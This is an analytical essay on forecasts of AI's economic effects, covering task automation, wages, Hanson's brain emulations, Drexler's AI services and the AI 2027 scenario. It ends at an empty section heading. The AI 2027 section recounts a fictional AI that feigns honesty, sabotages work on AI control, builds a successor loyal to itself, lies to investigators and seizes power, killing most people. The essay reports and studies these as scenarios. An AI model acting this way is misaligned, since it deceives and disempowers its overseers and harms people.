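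Restrepo adds that the speed of the fall depends on what is holding automation back. If computing power is scarce, firms automate a task only when it becomes worthwhile, and wages change gradually. If computing power is plentiful but nobody yet knows how to automate a task, a discovery can cut the pay of everyone with a particular skill at once. Until then, those workers may have earned a large premium because only they could do a task that everybody wanted to automate.

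### Paid work that might remain

The economist Daniel Susskind gives three reasons why people might still have paid work even if machines were more productive at every task.

Comparative advantage is the principle that a producer should specialise in what it gives up least to do. Susskind imagines that the footballer Lionel Messi is also the world's fastest knitter. Messi should still leave the knitting to others, since it would take time away from football. Similarly, machines might be better than people at every task and still leave some tasks to people because the machines are more valuable elsewhere. But Susskind points out that the principle doesn't determine how many tasks would be left to people or whether those tasks would pay enough to live on. Restrepo adds that when one trading partner is much larger than the other, it usually makes both goods and sets their prices. In his model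 the machines are the larger partner, so people compete with them even in the work people do relatively best.

People may also prefer to have a person do the work. They may value the human effort behind a painting, enjoy watching people test their limits, or want someone who can feel their distress, not just recognise it. Chess remained popular after computers beat the best human players. Still, tastes can change, and few people will keep choosing a human doctor no matter how much better AI gets. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far superior AI system because it lacked "the human touch".

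Susskind's third reason is that some people believe, on moral grounds, that only a human should sentence a prisoner or decide to fire a weapon. This limit lasts only if the belief doesn't depend on results, as when someone thinks a prisoner is owed judgement by another person. Someone who wants human judges because they make fewer mistakes should change her mind once machines make fewer.

The last two reasons partly depend on what counts as a task. If the task is "comfort a dying patient as another mortal", then by definition no machine can do it. The AI Impacts surveys excluded such tasks with an instruction to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage. These jobs could employ many people or very few, and no model can determine the number without assuming what people will want.

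### Estimates from 2026

Most of the results so far describe a distant limit. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a preliminary paper, examines how quickly an economy with bottlenecks might approach it. The paper uses an elasticity of 0.3, which makes tasks even harder to replace than in the examples above. If AI did everything software does today with infinite productivity, output would rise by less than 2 percent, because software accounts for only about 2 percent of the economy.

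They also consider AI that does all cognitive work, which they value at a third of the economy. At the elasticity they assume, infinite productivity in that work would raise output by less than a fifth. At an elasticity of 0.5 the gain is 50 percent, and at 0.75 output more than triples. The result therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody has measured in an economy where a third of all work is free.

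The calculation also assumes that displaced workers do not move into the remaining tasks. Suppose instead that all the office workers moved to manual jobs, doubling the labour available there, and did them as well as the people already in those jobs. The gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would then be about 48 percent instead of less than a fifth. Many office workers would be worse at manual jobs than the people already doing them, so the true gain would probably lie between these two figures.

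As a first step in projecting growth, Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its later growth in total factor productivity, or output per unit of all inputs combined.

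Their two simulations give very different futures:

- If AI continues the pattern of private business, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been if growth had stayed constant.
- If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 percent and passes 6 percent by 2030. Once the last bottleneck is gone, income becomes infinite around 2060.

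In the first simulation, the results are almost the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do all tasks or people keep 3 percent of them forever. Economic data from the next few decades might therefore not show which case applies. The second simulation is a thought experiment, since the American economy is not growing by 4.2 percent.

The historical estimates are shaky because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to classify which tasks firms had automated in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply, the estimated minimum advantage of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

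Jones (2026) also concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that large gains cannot come until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He adds that weak links might cause some dangers to arrive before those gains, since a system that is superhuman only at software could do little for growth and still help someone hack a virology laboratory. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) endorses his view that growth effects will be modest in the medium term.

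Critics mostly object to the timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth reaches only 13 percent by 2040 even in the faster simulation, and predicts at least 30 percent because its writer expects earlier automation. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) says the two groups disagree largely over how seriously bottlenecks constrain growth. Both could accept the equations and still disagree by decades about when the last bottleneck will disappear.

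### Taking the premise literally

Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally*, sets the timing aside. An economist who has worked at OpenAI, he asks what standard models imply if computers can do every task that any person can do, including physical tasks through robots. His draft starts with 100 million AI workers, all in the United States, whose number doubles every year. He puts them into the Cobb-Douglas formula, a textbook equation with an elasticity of one between capital and labour:

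$$Y = A K^{1/3} L^{2/3}$$

Cunningham writes that doubling the labour supply would raise output by a third each year, but the formula gives 59 percent, since $2^{2/3} \approx 1.59$. The labour supply wouldn't double at first, however. With about 170 million human workers, going from 100 to 200 million AI workers raises the total by 37 percent and output by about 23 percent. Either increase in output is far above the 3.5 percent that the median economist forecast for the late 2040s after rapid AI progress.

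Cunningham then answers several objections, including that firms might take decades to adopt the new workers. He argues that slow adoption would delay the boom by a few years but not prevent it. He supposes that the economy closes only 3.5 percent of the gap between its actual and potential output each year. If potential output doubles every year, it reaches 32 times its starting level after five years, and 3.5 percent of the gap is then more than the whole original economy.

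That reply works only if potential output can keep doubling while actual output lags. Chips, robots and power stations are part of actual output, so slow adoption would also slow the growth of the AI workforce. Cunningham does accept that land, energy and minerals must eventually limit growth.

His answer on bottlenecks is stronger. If an essential task still requires a person, machines cannot yet do everything, so the objection is about when AGI will arrive. He thinks this explains the modest forecasts of Jones and Tonetti. He replies that a preference for human services might preserve some wages while the output of everything else kept doubling. He also doubts the preference is very strong, since people have spent two centuries replacing local tailors and musicians with factory clothes and recordings.

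### What the models leave unchanged

The AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit made a more basic objection in February 2026. He argued that most economic models of a world after AGI change what machines can do but keep the surrounding society much as it is. In these models, property remains secure, states still enforce contracts, and people keep their own preferences and remain the consumers for whom the economy produces. He says the mathematics may be correct, but the results depend mostly on the assumptions, which are often so familiar that nobody states them.

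Property rights often amount to an entry in a database that a state is willing and able to enforce. In Restrepo's model, the owners of computing power receive the income from it because he assumes a competitive market with secure ownership. The model's zone without AI would also need someone to protect it. If AI systems did the work of the police, the courts and the army, whether owners kept their property would depend on who controlled those systems. People might also lose political influence along with their economic role, an effect that wage equations cannot capture.

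Kulveit compares people's preferences in such a world to those of a five-year-old. Her parents know much more than she does and can often change what she wants by explaining or showing her something new. If AI systems could do the same to adults, it would be hard to measure people's welfare by whether they got what they wanted. AI systems might also own capital and pursue their own goals, and some of the economy's consumption would then be theirs.

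Even the distinction between capital and labour may break down, because owners can copy an AI system like capital, but it can learn and act like a worker. Copying also weakens the argument from comparative advantage. Messi cannot play football and knit at the same time, but a company can run a second copy of an AI system that is good at both. The cost of using AI for a task is then the price of another copy. Kulveit says that comparative advantage is consistent with wages 10,000 times lower than today's minimum wage.

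This is consistent with Restrepo's claim that total wages would not fall. If a machine could translate for a ten-thousandth of a translator's fee, her pay for translating would fall to that level. In Restrepo's model, she would move to whatever task saved the most computing power, and most goods would be far cheaper. But if scarce land kept food expensive, she could still go hungry.

One reader of Kulveit's argument asked which conclusions fail, since predictions of explosive growth or a falling labour share still seem to hold if some consumers are AI systems. This is a fair reply about output, because an economy might well grow by 30 percent a year whoever consumed the goods. But Restrepo also concludes that society becomes richer, which holds for people only if they own the computers or can tax the owners.

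Not all economists have ignored these questions. Anton Korinek, whom Kulveit names as an exception, has said that an economy could be run entirely by and for machines. He has also studied how governments could raise money when there is little labour income to tax, first by taxing consumption and later by taxing the accumulation of AI capital. Another economist agreed with Kulveit and blamed academic publishing, saying that reviewers dislike unfamiliar assumptions.

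Kulveit also offers some arithmetic. If an analysis relies on ten assumptions that could each reverse its conclusion, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, all ten hold with a probability of

$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$$

or 0.6 percent. The calculation treats the assumptions as independent, although secure property and stable governments probably stand or fall together. A model can also give a correct answer to a narrow question when several of its background assumptions are wrong. Kulveit accepts narrow models whose makers say clearly where they apply. His complaint is about readers and writers who then treat the results as forecasts.

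### Why GDP and wages become poor measures

Gross domestic product (GDP) weights goods by their prices. When AI makes something very cheap, further improvements in it hardly affect the total, however useful they are. Suppose that output doubles every year in half of an economy's tasks and stays constant in the other half, and that the elasticity of substitution between the two halves is 0.5. Total output grows by 33 percent in the first year, then by 20, 11, 6 and 3 percent. By the fifth year, growth looks ordinary even though output in half of the tasks is still doubling annually. Coey (2025) uses this point to argue against citing such slowdowns to play down AI. Living standards may improve greatly in many areas while aggregate growth stagnates.

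GDP could also rise enormously without improving anyone's life. If data centres mostly produced chips and power stations for more data centres, that output would count as investment, and so as part of GDP. In the $Y = AK$ economy, owners could invest nearly all output for decades while people consumed no more than before.

Economists adjust wages for prices, but there may be no sensible way to average price changes when prices move very far in opposite directions. A day's pay might buy a thousand times more legal advice than today and half as much housing. Wages adjusted with a single price index could then show a huge rise for someone who can no longer afford to live near her family. The average wage is also a poor measure of income once most income comes from owning machines. In Restrepo's model, two workers could earn the same wage, but only the one with shares in a data centre would become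 steadily richer.

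## Hanson's emulated minds and Drexler's AI services

In Restrepo's model, the only thing that matters about a machine is how much computing power it needs to replace a worker. Robin Hanson and the engineer Eric Drexler tried to say more about the future by assuming a particular kind of machine. Hanson, who had disputed Vinge's claim that nobody can foresee a world with greater-than-human intelligence, imagined computer copies of human brains. Drexler imagined a huge collection of services with no single mind running them.

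### Brain emulation

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) works out what would follow if the first cheap human-level AI were a brain emulation, or "em". Engineers would make an em by scanning a particular person's brain and running a computer model that reproduces its connections and patterns of signals. The em would start with that person's memories, skills and habits, and could control a robot or live in virtual reality. The engineers would need good scanners, models of brain cells and cheap computers, but they would not need to know how the brain thinks, much as someone can copy a program without being able to read its code.

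Hanson assumes that anyone with the hardware can copy an emulated mind, or em, and run it at various speeds, but that brains are too complex for engineers to redesign beyond a limited set of tweaks. Ems therefore think much as people do, which lets him apply standard results from economics, psychology and sociology. He takes each field in turn and fits its results into one consistent scenario.

The premise also removes the problem of uneven capability. With a suitable robot body, an em of a good nurse could immediately do everything the nurse can. If engineers emulated people from every occupation, ems would match human workers at all their tasks at about the same time.

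### From copying to subsistence wages

The first step uses the economics of supply and demand. Suppose an em accountant could earn \$50,000 a year and costs \$5,000 a year to run. Whoever makes another copy gains up to \$45,000, so people keep making copies, and competition among the copies pushes pay down. This continues for as long as the hourly wage $w$ is above the hourly running cost $c$, so eventually

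$$w \approx c$$

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* calls this model a colossal failure for biological people but argues that it would hold for minds that people can copy like software. Hanson estimates that almost all wages would fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of running an emulated mind once engineers had scanned 1,000 competing workers and found 1,000 useful tweaks.

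In a review also titled *The Age of Em* (2016), Bayesian Investor asks whether em wages would be 50 percent or 1 percent above subsistence. An em that pays for its hardware around the clock has to work a share $c/w$ of the time, where $c$ is its hourly running cost and $w$ is its hourly wage. It would work 16 hours a day at 50 percent above subsistence, and all but 14 minutes of the day at 1 percent. Hanson suggests a working day of perhaps 12 hours, which requires a wage of about twice the running cost.

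Hanson expects the share of income that goes to wages to rise, while in Restrepo's model it falls towards zero. Much of this contrast arises because Hanson counts ems as workers and Restrepo counts computers as capital. In both economies, computers do most of the work and people who own nothing fare badly. In a passage from his book quoted in *Hanson's Predictions*, Hanson warns that people without assets, charity or government support are likely to starve.

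### Speed, cities and short-lived copies

Running an em a thousand times faster requires roughly a thousand times as much hardware, so an hour of its thinking costs about the same at either speed. Hanson expects a thousand times human speed to be typical. At that speed, distance becomes a serious obstacle. A signal travelling at the speed of light takes a ten-thousandth of a second to go 15 kilometres and back:

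$$\frac{2 \times 15\ \text{km}}{300{,}000\ \text{km/s}} \times 1{,}000 = 0.1\ \text{seconds}$$

An emulated mind running a thousand times faster than a human would experience a signal delay of a ten-thousandth of a second as a tenth of a second, short enough for ordinary conversation. Between London and New York, it would wait at least 37 seconds for each reply, and an hour's flight would feel like six weeks.

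Hanson draws on the finding from urban economics that people and firms gain from being close together, while congestion limits how large cities grow. Ems can meet in virtual reality without travelling, so he expects most of them to live in a few huge, dense cities, with cooling pipes filling about half the space. Hanson's colleague, the economist Bryan Caplan, objects in *Hanson's Predictions* that telecommuting has done little to enlarge cities and that virtual beings have few social reasons to live near one another. Hanson replies in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that virtual meetings would be almost as good as real ones only over short distances, and that perhaps a fifth of ems would do physical work.

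Employers would copy the most productive workers. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says most ems would be copies of the best few hundred people. He infers other traits from research on careers and personality. Ems would mostly be at the age when productivity peaks, which he puts at 50 or more. They would also tend to be conscientious, married and religious, because he thinks productive people tend to be.

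"Spurs" would do much of the work. These are copies that an em makes at the start of a working day and that end or retire when the day is over. A spur costs a half or a third as much as a lasting em, but whatever it learns is lost. With a 12-hour working day, not paying for the other 12 hours would by itself halve the cost.

Hanson thinks ems would regard the end of a spur as something like forgetting a day. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* quotes his view that deleting a copy a few hours old is usually "a rather small loss", and questions it. Social science offers little help here, because nobody has studied people who can copy themselves. Selection might still make Hanson's predicted attitude common, since employers would make few copies of anyone who refused to have them deleted.

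### An economy that doubles every month

Hanson expects the economy to grow about as fast as factories can reproduce themselves, because factories could produce hardware for ems as quickly as any other machine. He gives the example of a 3D printer that can print half its own parts in three days. If making the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks. He gets a similar figure from his earlier work on growth modes, and settles on a doubling time of one month. He expects the em era to last only a year or two. Two years of monthly doubling would make the economy about 17 million times larger.

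Caplan, in a review for Econlib (2016), calls this Hanson's "single craziest claim". He says zoning, scarce resources and any crucial task that ems do badly would slow growth, and that he would be amazed if ems even doubled today's growth rate. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that people could have said the same before farming or industry, and that a city that removed the obstacles might quickly dominate the world. His reply gives a reason to expect some places to try, but it doesn't show that removing a few obstacles would be enough for monthly doubling, which requires every important supply chain to keep pace.

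Biological people would live on investments in this booming economy. Hanson hopes that ems would leave their wealth alone, because ems would rely on the same laws and banks and would hope to retire too. Caplan points out that ems live through millennia in a single human year. Suppose each generation of ems has only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property. Over 100 generations, the chance that one of them does so is

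$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 39\%$$

Hanson accepts that he can offer few guarantees. He called peaceful retirement "a reasonable hope" and says he never meant it as an assurance.

### Would ems come first, and would they stay human?

Hanson expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. By 2026, AI systems were working on open problems in mathematics and nobody had emulated a human brain, so his order of events now looks very unlikely. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, he claims expertise on what would happen if cheap ems were the next great change, and less on how likely that is. This is a fair defence of his derivation, but it doesn't make the book a good guide to what will happen.

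In that post, Hanson is answering the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who also expects competition to change the minds themselves. Alexander predicts ems "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman". Hanson replies that human traits survived because they were useful. He says breaks make workers more productive, a wandering mind can notice hidden problems, and friendship and love help people form working relationships.

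Caplan reaches a similar conclusion to Alexander's by a different argument. He thinks human owners would copy the most "robot-like" people and keep the copies as slaves. Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that threats of pain are useful mainly for routine physical work, and that the world's most productive people are neither docile nor afraid of torture. Even American, French and German men who worked about 70 hours a week in the early nineteenth century were recognisably like people today. Hanson then read about the economics of slavery and reports in *Caplan Debate Status* that he still found no reason to expect ems to be fully enslaved.

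At Hanson's invitation, Caplan checked five random pages of the book and judged it about 80 percent wrong. Hanson set aside four of the 23 passages because of misreadings and similar problems, and counted 12 disagreements among the other 19, or 63 percent. Half of the 12 came from Caplan's assumption that ems would be robot-like. Hanson says that without it, Caplan would find only 31 percent of the passages wrong.

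Evidence about today's workers is less helpful on this question than Hanson suggests, because no employer has ever been able to edit a worker's mind and copy the best result a million times. A commenter on *Alexander on Age of Em* notes that a single em that did the same work with 10 percent less processing could take over an industry. That saving is a large advantage when wages are close to running costs. Many such edits could eventually produce minds to which human psychology no longer applies. Hanson limits his reply to the early em era, where it is most convincing.

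### How detail lowers probability

Specific stories are persuasive, but each added detail makes the whole story less likely to be true. Marcus makes this criticism of a later work in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, citing an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They described a politically active woman called Linda, and most people judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This judgment cannot be correct, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

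Kulveit's arithmetic about ten assumptions treated them as independent, but the steps of a story usually affect one another. For steps $A_1$ to $A_n$, the probability that all of them happen is

$$P(A_1)\times P(A_2 \mid A_1)\times \dots \times P(A_n \mid A_1,\dots,A_{n-1})$$

Each factor is the chance of a step if all the earlier ones have happened. Here is how it works for a short version of Hanson's story, with invented probabilities:

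| Step | Chance if earlier steps happen | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation arrives before other human-level AI | 20% | 20% |
| Owners can copy ems freely | 70% | 14% |
| Wages fall close to running costs | 90% | 12.6% |
| Ems' minds stay much like human minds | 60% | 7.6% |
| Most ems live in a few huge cities | 70% | 5.3% |
| Short-lived copies do most of the work | 60% | 3.2% |

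Every step after the first is more likely than not, but the whole story has about a 3 percent chance of coming true. Even if emulation were certain to come first, the chance would be only 16 percent.

The calculation is less damaging to individual conclusions. The wage prediction needs only the first three steps, so an error about cities would not affect it. Hanson expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and at least 10 percent overall, which is a much weaker claim than that the whole story will come true. He also discusses variations, such as laws against copying and faster progress in other AI. Baum (2017), in *Book Review*, complains that the book sometimes gets bogged down in details, but values it as a baseline for further study.

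### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, begins with how people develop and use AI. Companies use it to perform tasks, which he calls services, and new AI comes from research and development, which also consists of tasks. His main argument is short:

1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
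3. Advances in AI will therefore make it possible to automate and speed up all of AI research.

Good imagined a machine that designs its own successor. In Drexler's version, one system might search for better network designs, another might design chips, and a third might write tests. None needs to be able to do the others' work or have plans of its own. Better tools speed up the research that produces the next tools, so an intelligence explosion could happen across an industry without any machine rewriting itself.

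The same process could produce services for everyone else. A hospital, for example, could describe the software it needed to schedule operations. One service would interpret the request and ask questions, others would propose, build and test a system, and another would monitor it in use. Drexler calls the whole collection of services comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. In his slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) writes that "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI", meaning that if this process worked for any task, the collection would be generally intelligent even if every part of it were specialised.

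Drexler also separates learning from competence. A person learns on the job, but developers can train an AI system and then release a fixed version that learns nothing more. In his example, a superhuman translator might know more history, chemistry and psychology than anyone alive, yet use that knowledge only to translate. Gathering money or resisting shutdown would make it worse at this bounded task, so the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom about useful subgoals don't apply to it, though they may still apply to the company that owns it.

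The main problem then becomes what people choose to do with such services. Drexler warns that crime, military instability and economic disruption could arrive sooner than expected. He doubts that competition would force leaders to hand strategic decisions to AI, because speed matters less for those decisions than in battle or trading, and people can evaluate the advice. He draws far fewer conclusions than Hanson about wages, cities or daily life, since many kinds of society could use the same services. The slides describe the account as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", so some of it is advice about what developers should build.

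### Would people build agents anyway?

Drexler argues that an agent with open-ended goals would be harder to build than a set of services and would add nothing of comparable value. One reader objected that someone who wants more money would pay a lot for a system that finds opportunities and acts on them without supervision. Supervision also takes time. If a project has 200 steps and a manager spends five minutes approving each one, the approvals alone take almost 17 hours, while a competitor who lets the system decide may finish the same day.

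Drexler agrees that people will want AI systems that plan and act, and his model includes agents built for particular tasks. The objection therefore succeeds only if agents with broad goals beat limited ones by enough to justify the risk. He leaves open whether a group of services could start to behave like an agent nobody intended to build, and says the conditions for avoiding this need more study. Advanced services could make dangerous agents easier to build, though he thinks they could also provide the security to contain them.

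OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report. Four years later, in a retrospective also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler wrote that his abstract model fitted reality "quite well", although language models had developed very differently from anything he had anticipated. Companies sell AI as a service and release fixed versions of it, as he described. But the same language model can translate a letter, write a program and give medical advice, so the specialised services he pictured are often one general system with different instructions.

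### The systems of 2026

The leading systems of 2026 have learned many human patterns because developers train them largely on human writing, but they are not emulations of anyone's brain. They are also not purely bounded services, because they can carry out long assignments, as GPT-6 Astra did when it ran an experiment in Epoch's test.

Hanson's argument about copying still applies to AI systems that are not emulations. If an AI system can do a whole job, competition pushes the price of that job towards the cost of running another copy, whether or not the copy has a human mind. Companies also routinely start a copy of a model for one task and end it afterwards, much like Hanson's spurs. But these systems are better at some tasks than others, so they take over some parts of a job long before the rest, and wages may rise before they fall. The sudden replacement of workers that Hanson describes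 depends on machines arriving with the full range of human abilities.

Most of Hanson's social predictions depend on ems having human minds. Research on breaks, marriage or ageing can't be used to predict the behaviour of software that doesn't tire or grow old. His hope that ems would respect human property also depends on their wanting to retire, a reason that doesn't apply to an AI system with no savings and no old age.

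Drexler's argument about automating research applies to any systems that can do the tasks, whatever their internal design, but his reassurance about agents depends on keeping their tasks bounded. A developer can turn a general model from a translator into an agent by giving it a broader goal and access to email, a bank account or other software. The limits on what it does then depend less on how it was built than on which permissions people give it and how well they can enforce them.

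## AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story with a date for every step. Hanson and Drexler had said little about when their machines would arrive. The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before because he thought it was acting recklessly. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI outdoes people at every cognitive task by December 2027. After a committee vote, the story splits into two endings. In one, AI kills almost everyone in 2030, and in the other people stay in control.

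### How the authors built it

Kokotajlo wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Scott Alexander, the blogger who had argued with Hanson about ems, rewrote it in a livelier style. They wrote one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. After finishing the first, they added a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same premises.

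AI 2027 drew on feedback from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises. In each exercise, 8 to 14 players spend four hours simulating the development of AGI, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. Sometimes governments let the leading company take over, sometimes the AI has goals its developers never intended, and a few games have ended in a third world war.

Five separate forecasts support the scenario, covering computing power, the date of the first superhuman coder, the time from there to superintelligence (the "takeoff"), the goals AI might acquire, and the security of AI companies against theft. The coder forecast relies heavily on METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the longest software tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability. The time horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and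 about every four months since. If the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AI would succeed four times out of five at tasks that take a skilled person years.

### The speed-up at each step

OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can do AI research. AI 2027 measures the company's progress with a multiplier $m$. If $m$ is 3, OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. The multiplier includes time spent waiting for experiments.

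| Date in the story | AI system | Ability | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Codes well but fails at simple long tasks | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Almost matches the best research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Outdoes every human coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | Does most of the research | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Outdoes every human AI researcher | 50 |

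The multiplier applies only to algorithms, which the authors credit with about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its normal pace. Overall progress therefore speeds up by about

$$\frac{m+1}{2}$$

or 5.5 times in June 2027, when $m$ is 10.

These multipliers are small compared with the workforce. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Progress in algorithms only quadruples, because experiments still take time and each extra coder adds less. The authors have thus allowed for the bottlenecks that economists stress, though the size of the allowance is a guess. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, suppose that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster and research as a whole about five times faster.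 If $c$ is the share of research time that coding used to take, faster coding alone would give that result only if

$$\frac{1}{(1-c)+c/100}=5$$

which makes $c$ about 81 percent. They also count indirect gains, such as being able to put the most promising projects first, so they don't need coding to have taken that much of the time. They write that they don't know the true figure and are giving their best guess.

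### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

For the takeoff, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long each step would take if people did all the research with a fixed supply of computers. They then divide that time by the multiplier, which rises during the step.

| Step | Research time for people alone (median) | 80% interval | Multiplier during the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap at all | 1.5 to 10 years, if there is a gap | 5 to 25 |
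| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 2.3 to 380 years | 25 to 250 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years | 250 to 2,000 |

The second step requires 19 years of research by people alone, which would take about nine months at 25 times normal speed and four weeks at 250 times. With the multiplier rising from 25 to 250 during the step, it takes around four months. If people alone would need 380 years, the step would take about six years. For the third step, the top of the interval is a million years, which would still take 500 years at 2,000 times normal speed.

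The forecast's ranges are so wide that it rules out very little. If a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the median date for superintelligence is April 2028, but the 80 percent interval runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. The story puts superintelligence in December 2027, four months before the model's median. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

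The date of each milestone depends on its hardest part, as it does with "every human task". A superhuman coder, for example, has to match the best engineers at all the coding that AI research involves.

### Where the trend lines run out

Up to the end of 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From January 2027, those trends stop being straight because AI affects its own development, and the scenario calls the result "inherently much less predictable". It describes as plausible that progress from a good research engineer to superhuman ability at every task would go five times faster or slower than in the story. That progress takes most of 2027 in the story, so it could take as little as ten weeks or as long as five years.

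The tabletop exercises in AI 2027 begin in April 2027 because that is the last period its authors consider "anywhere close to a robust prediction". After that, they expect governments to consider extreme moves. By October 2027 the story depends on the plans of AI systems cleverer than any person, and the authors compare their task to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They continue the story anyway because they think the project would lose much of its value if they only made the abstract claim that the AI would find some way to win.

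The plot therefore continues well past the point where the numbers support it. The takeoff forecast gives multipliers for late 2027, but no model predicts that a whistleblower will leak a memo to the *New York Times* that October, or that a committee will meet afterwards.

### A vote of six to four

The memo is about Agent-4, which OpenBrain trained mainly to succeed at difficult tasks. The company could check its honesty only on questions with clear answers. Agent-4 has learned to look honest and to treat the company's rules as a nuisance. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging work on keeping AI under control, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A joint committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

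In the first ending the AI Futures Project wrote, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company. Agent-5 wins officials over with excellent advice and persuades the American government to build robot factories and weapons. In 2029, it and its Chinese counterpart make a deal that looks like a peace treaty, and a joint successor replaces them both. That system kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030, when people are in the way of its factories.

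In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share memories, questions the copies separately and catches them telling contradictory lies. It shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4 by then. The American government shuts down the trailing companies' projects and sells OpenBrain most of their computing power, which restores its lead. By April 2028, OpenBrain has a superintelligence called Safer-4. A handful of executives and officials end up with enormous power. The AI Futures Project stresses that it does not recommend this course.

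The story switches from one ending to the other if two members change their votes. Superintelligence arrives only four months later in the slowdown ending, so in this account the delay matters much less than whether anyone can read the AI's reasoning. AI 2027 says its whole story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if the first AI to automate research still thought in mostly faithful English.

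### The authors' grades and later dates

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They concluded that events were moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Progress was surprisingly slow on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, where they had expected a score of 85 percent by mid-2025.

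They convert the grade into new dates. In the story, the takeoff begins about 20 months after publication and ends after about 32. At 65 percent of the pace,

$$\frac{20}{0.65}\approx 31 \text{ months} \qquad \frac{32}{0.65}\approx 49 \text{ months}$$

which puts the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. Computing power and research staff will probably grow more slowly in the coming years, and allowing for this moves the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

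The 65 percent figure depends partly on the averaging method, since it is an average across categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, although *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* considers that a worse indicator. At 84 percent, the same calculation would start the takeoff in spring 2027. The AI Futures Project (2026) also says that the grade is arguably too harsh, because the original estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025 was too high. That estimate was made before METR published its study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

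The forecasters have moved their expected dates both earlier and later. When they published, 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI but not their median. Even the most likely year can be improbable, because the remaining probability is spread over many later years. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. In December 2025, they adopted a new model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Much of the difference came from expecting AI to help less before coding is fully automated.

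Then the forecasts moved earlier again. The new milestone is an "Automated Coder", AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount from the early 2030s. The most recent revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortened their timelines slightly more. Kokotajlo's median is now a little over a year later than the date in the story. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by a METR researcher, gives a later date, but it uses deliberately conservative assumptions and doesn't cover the takeoff.

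### How much AI research AI is doing

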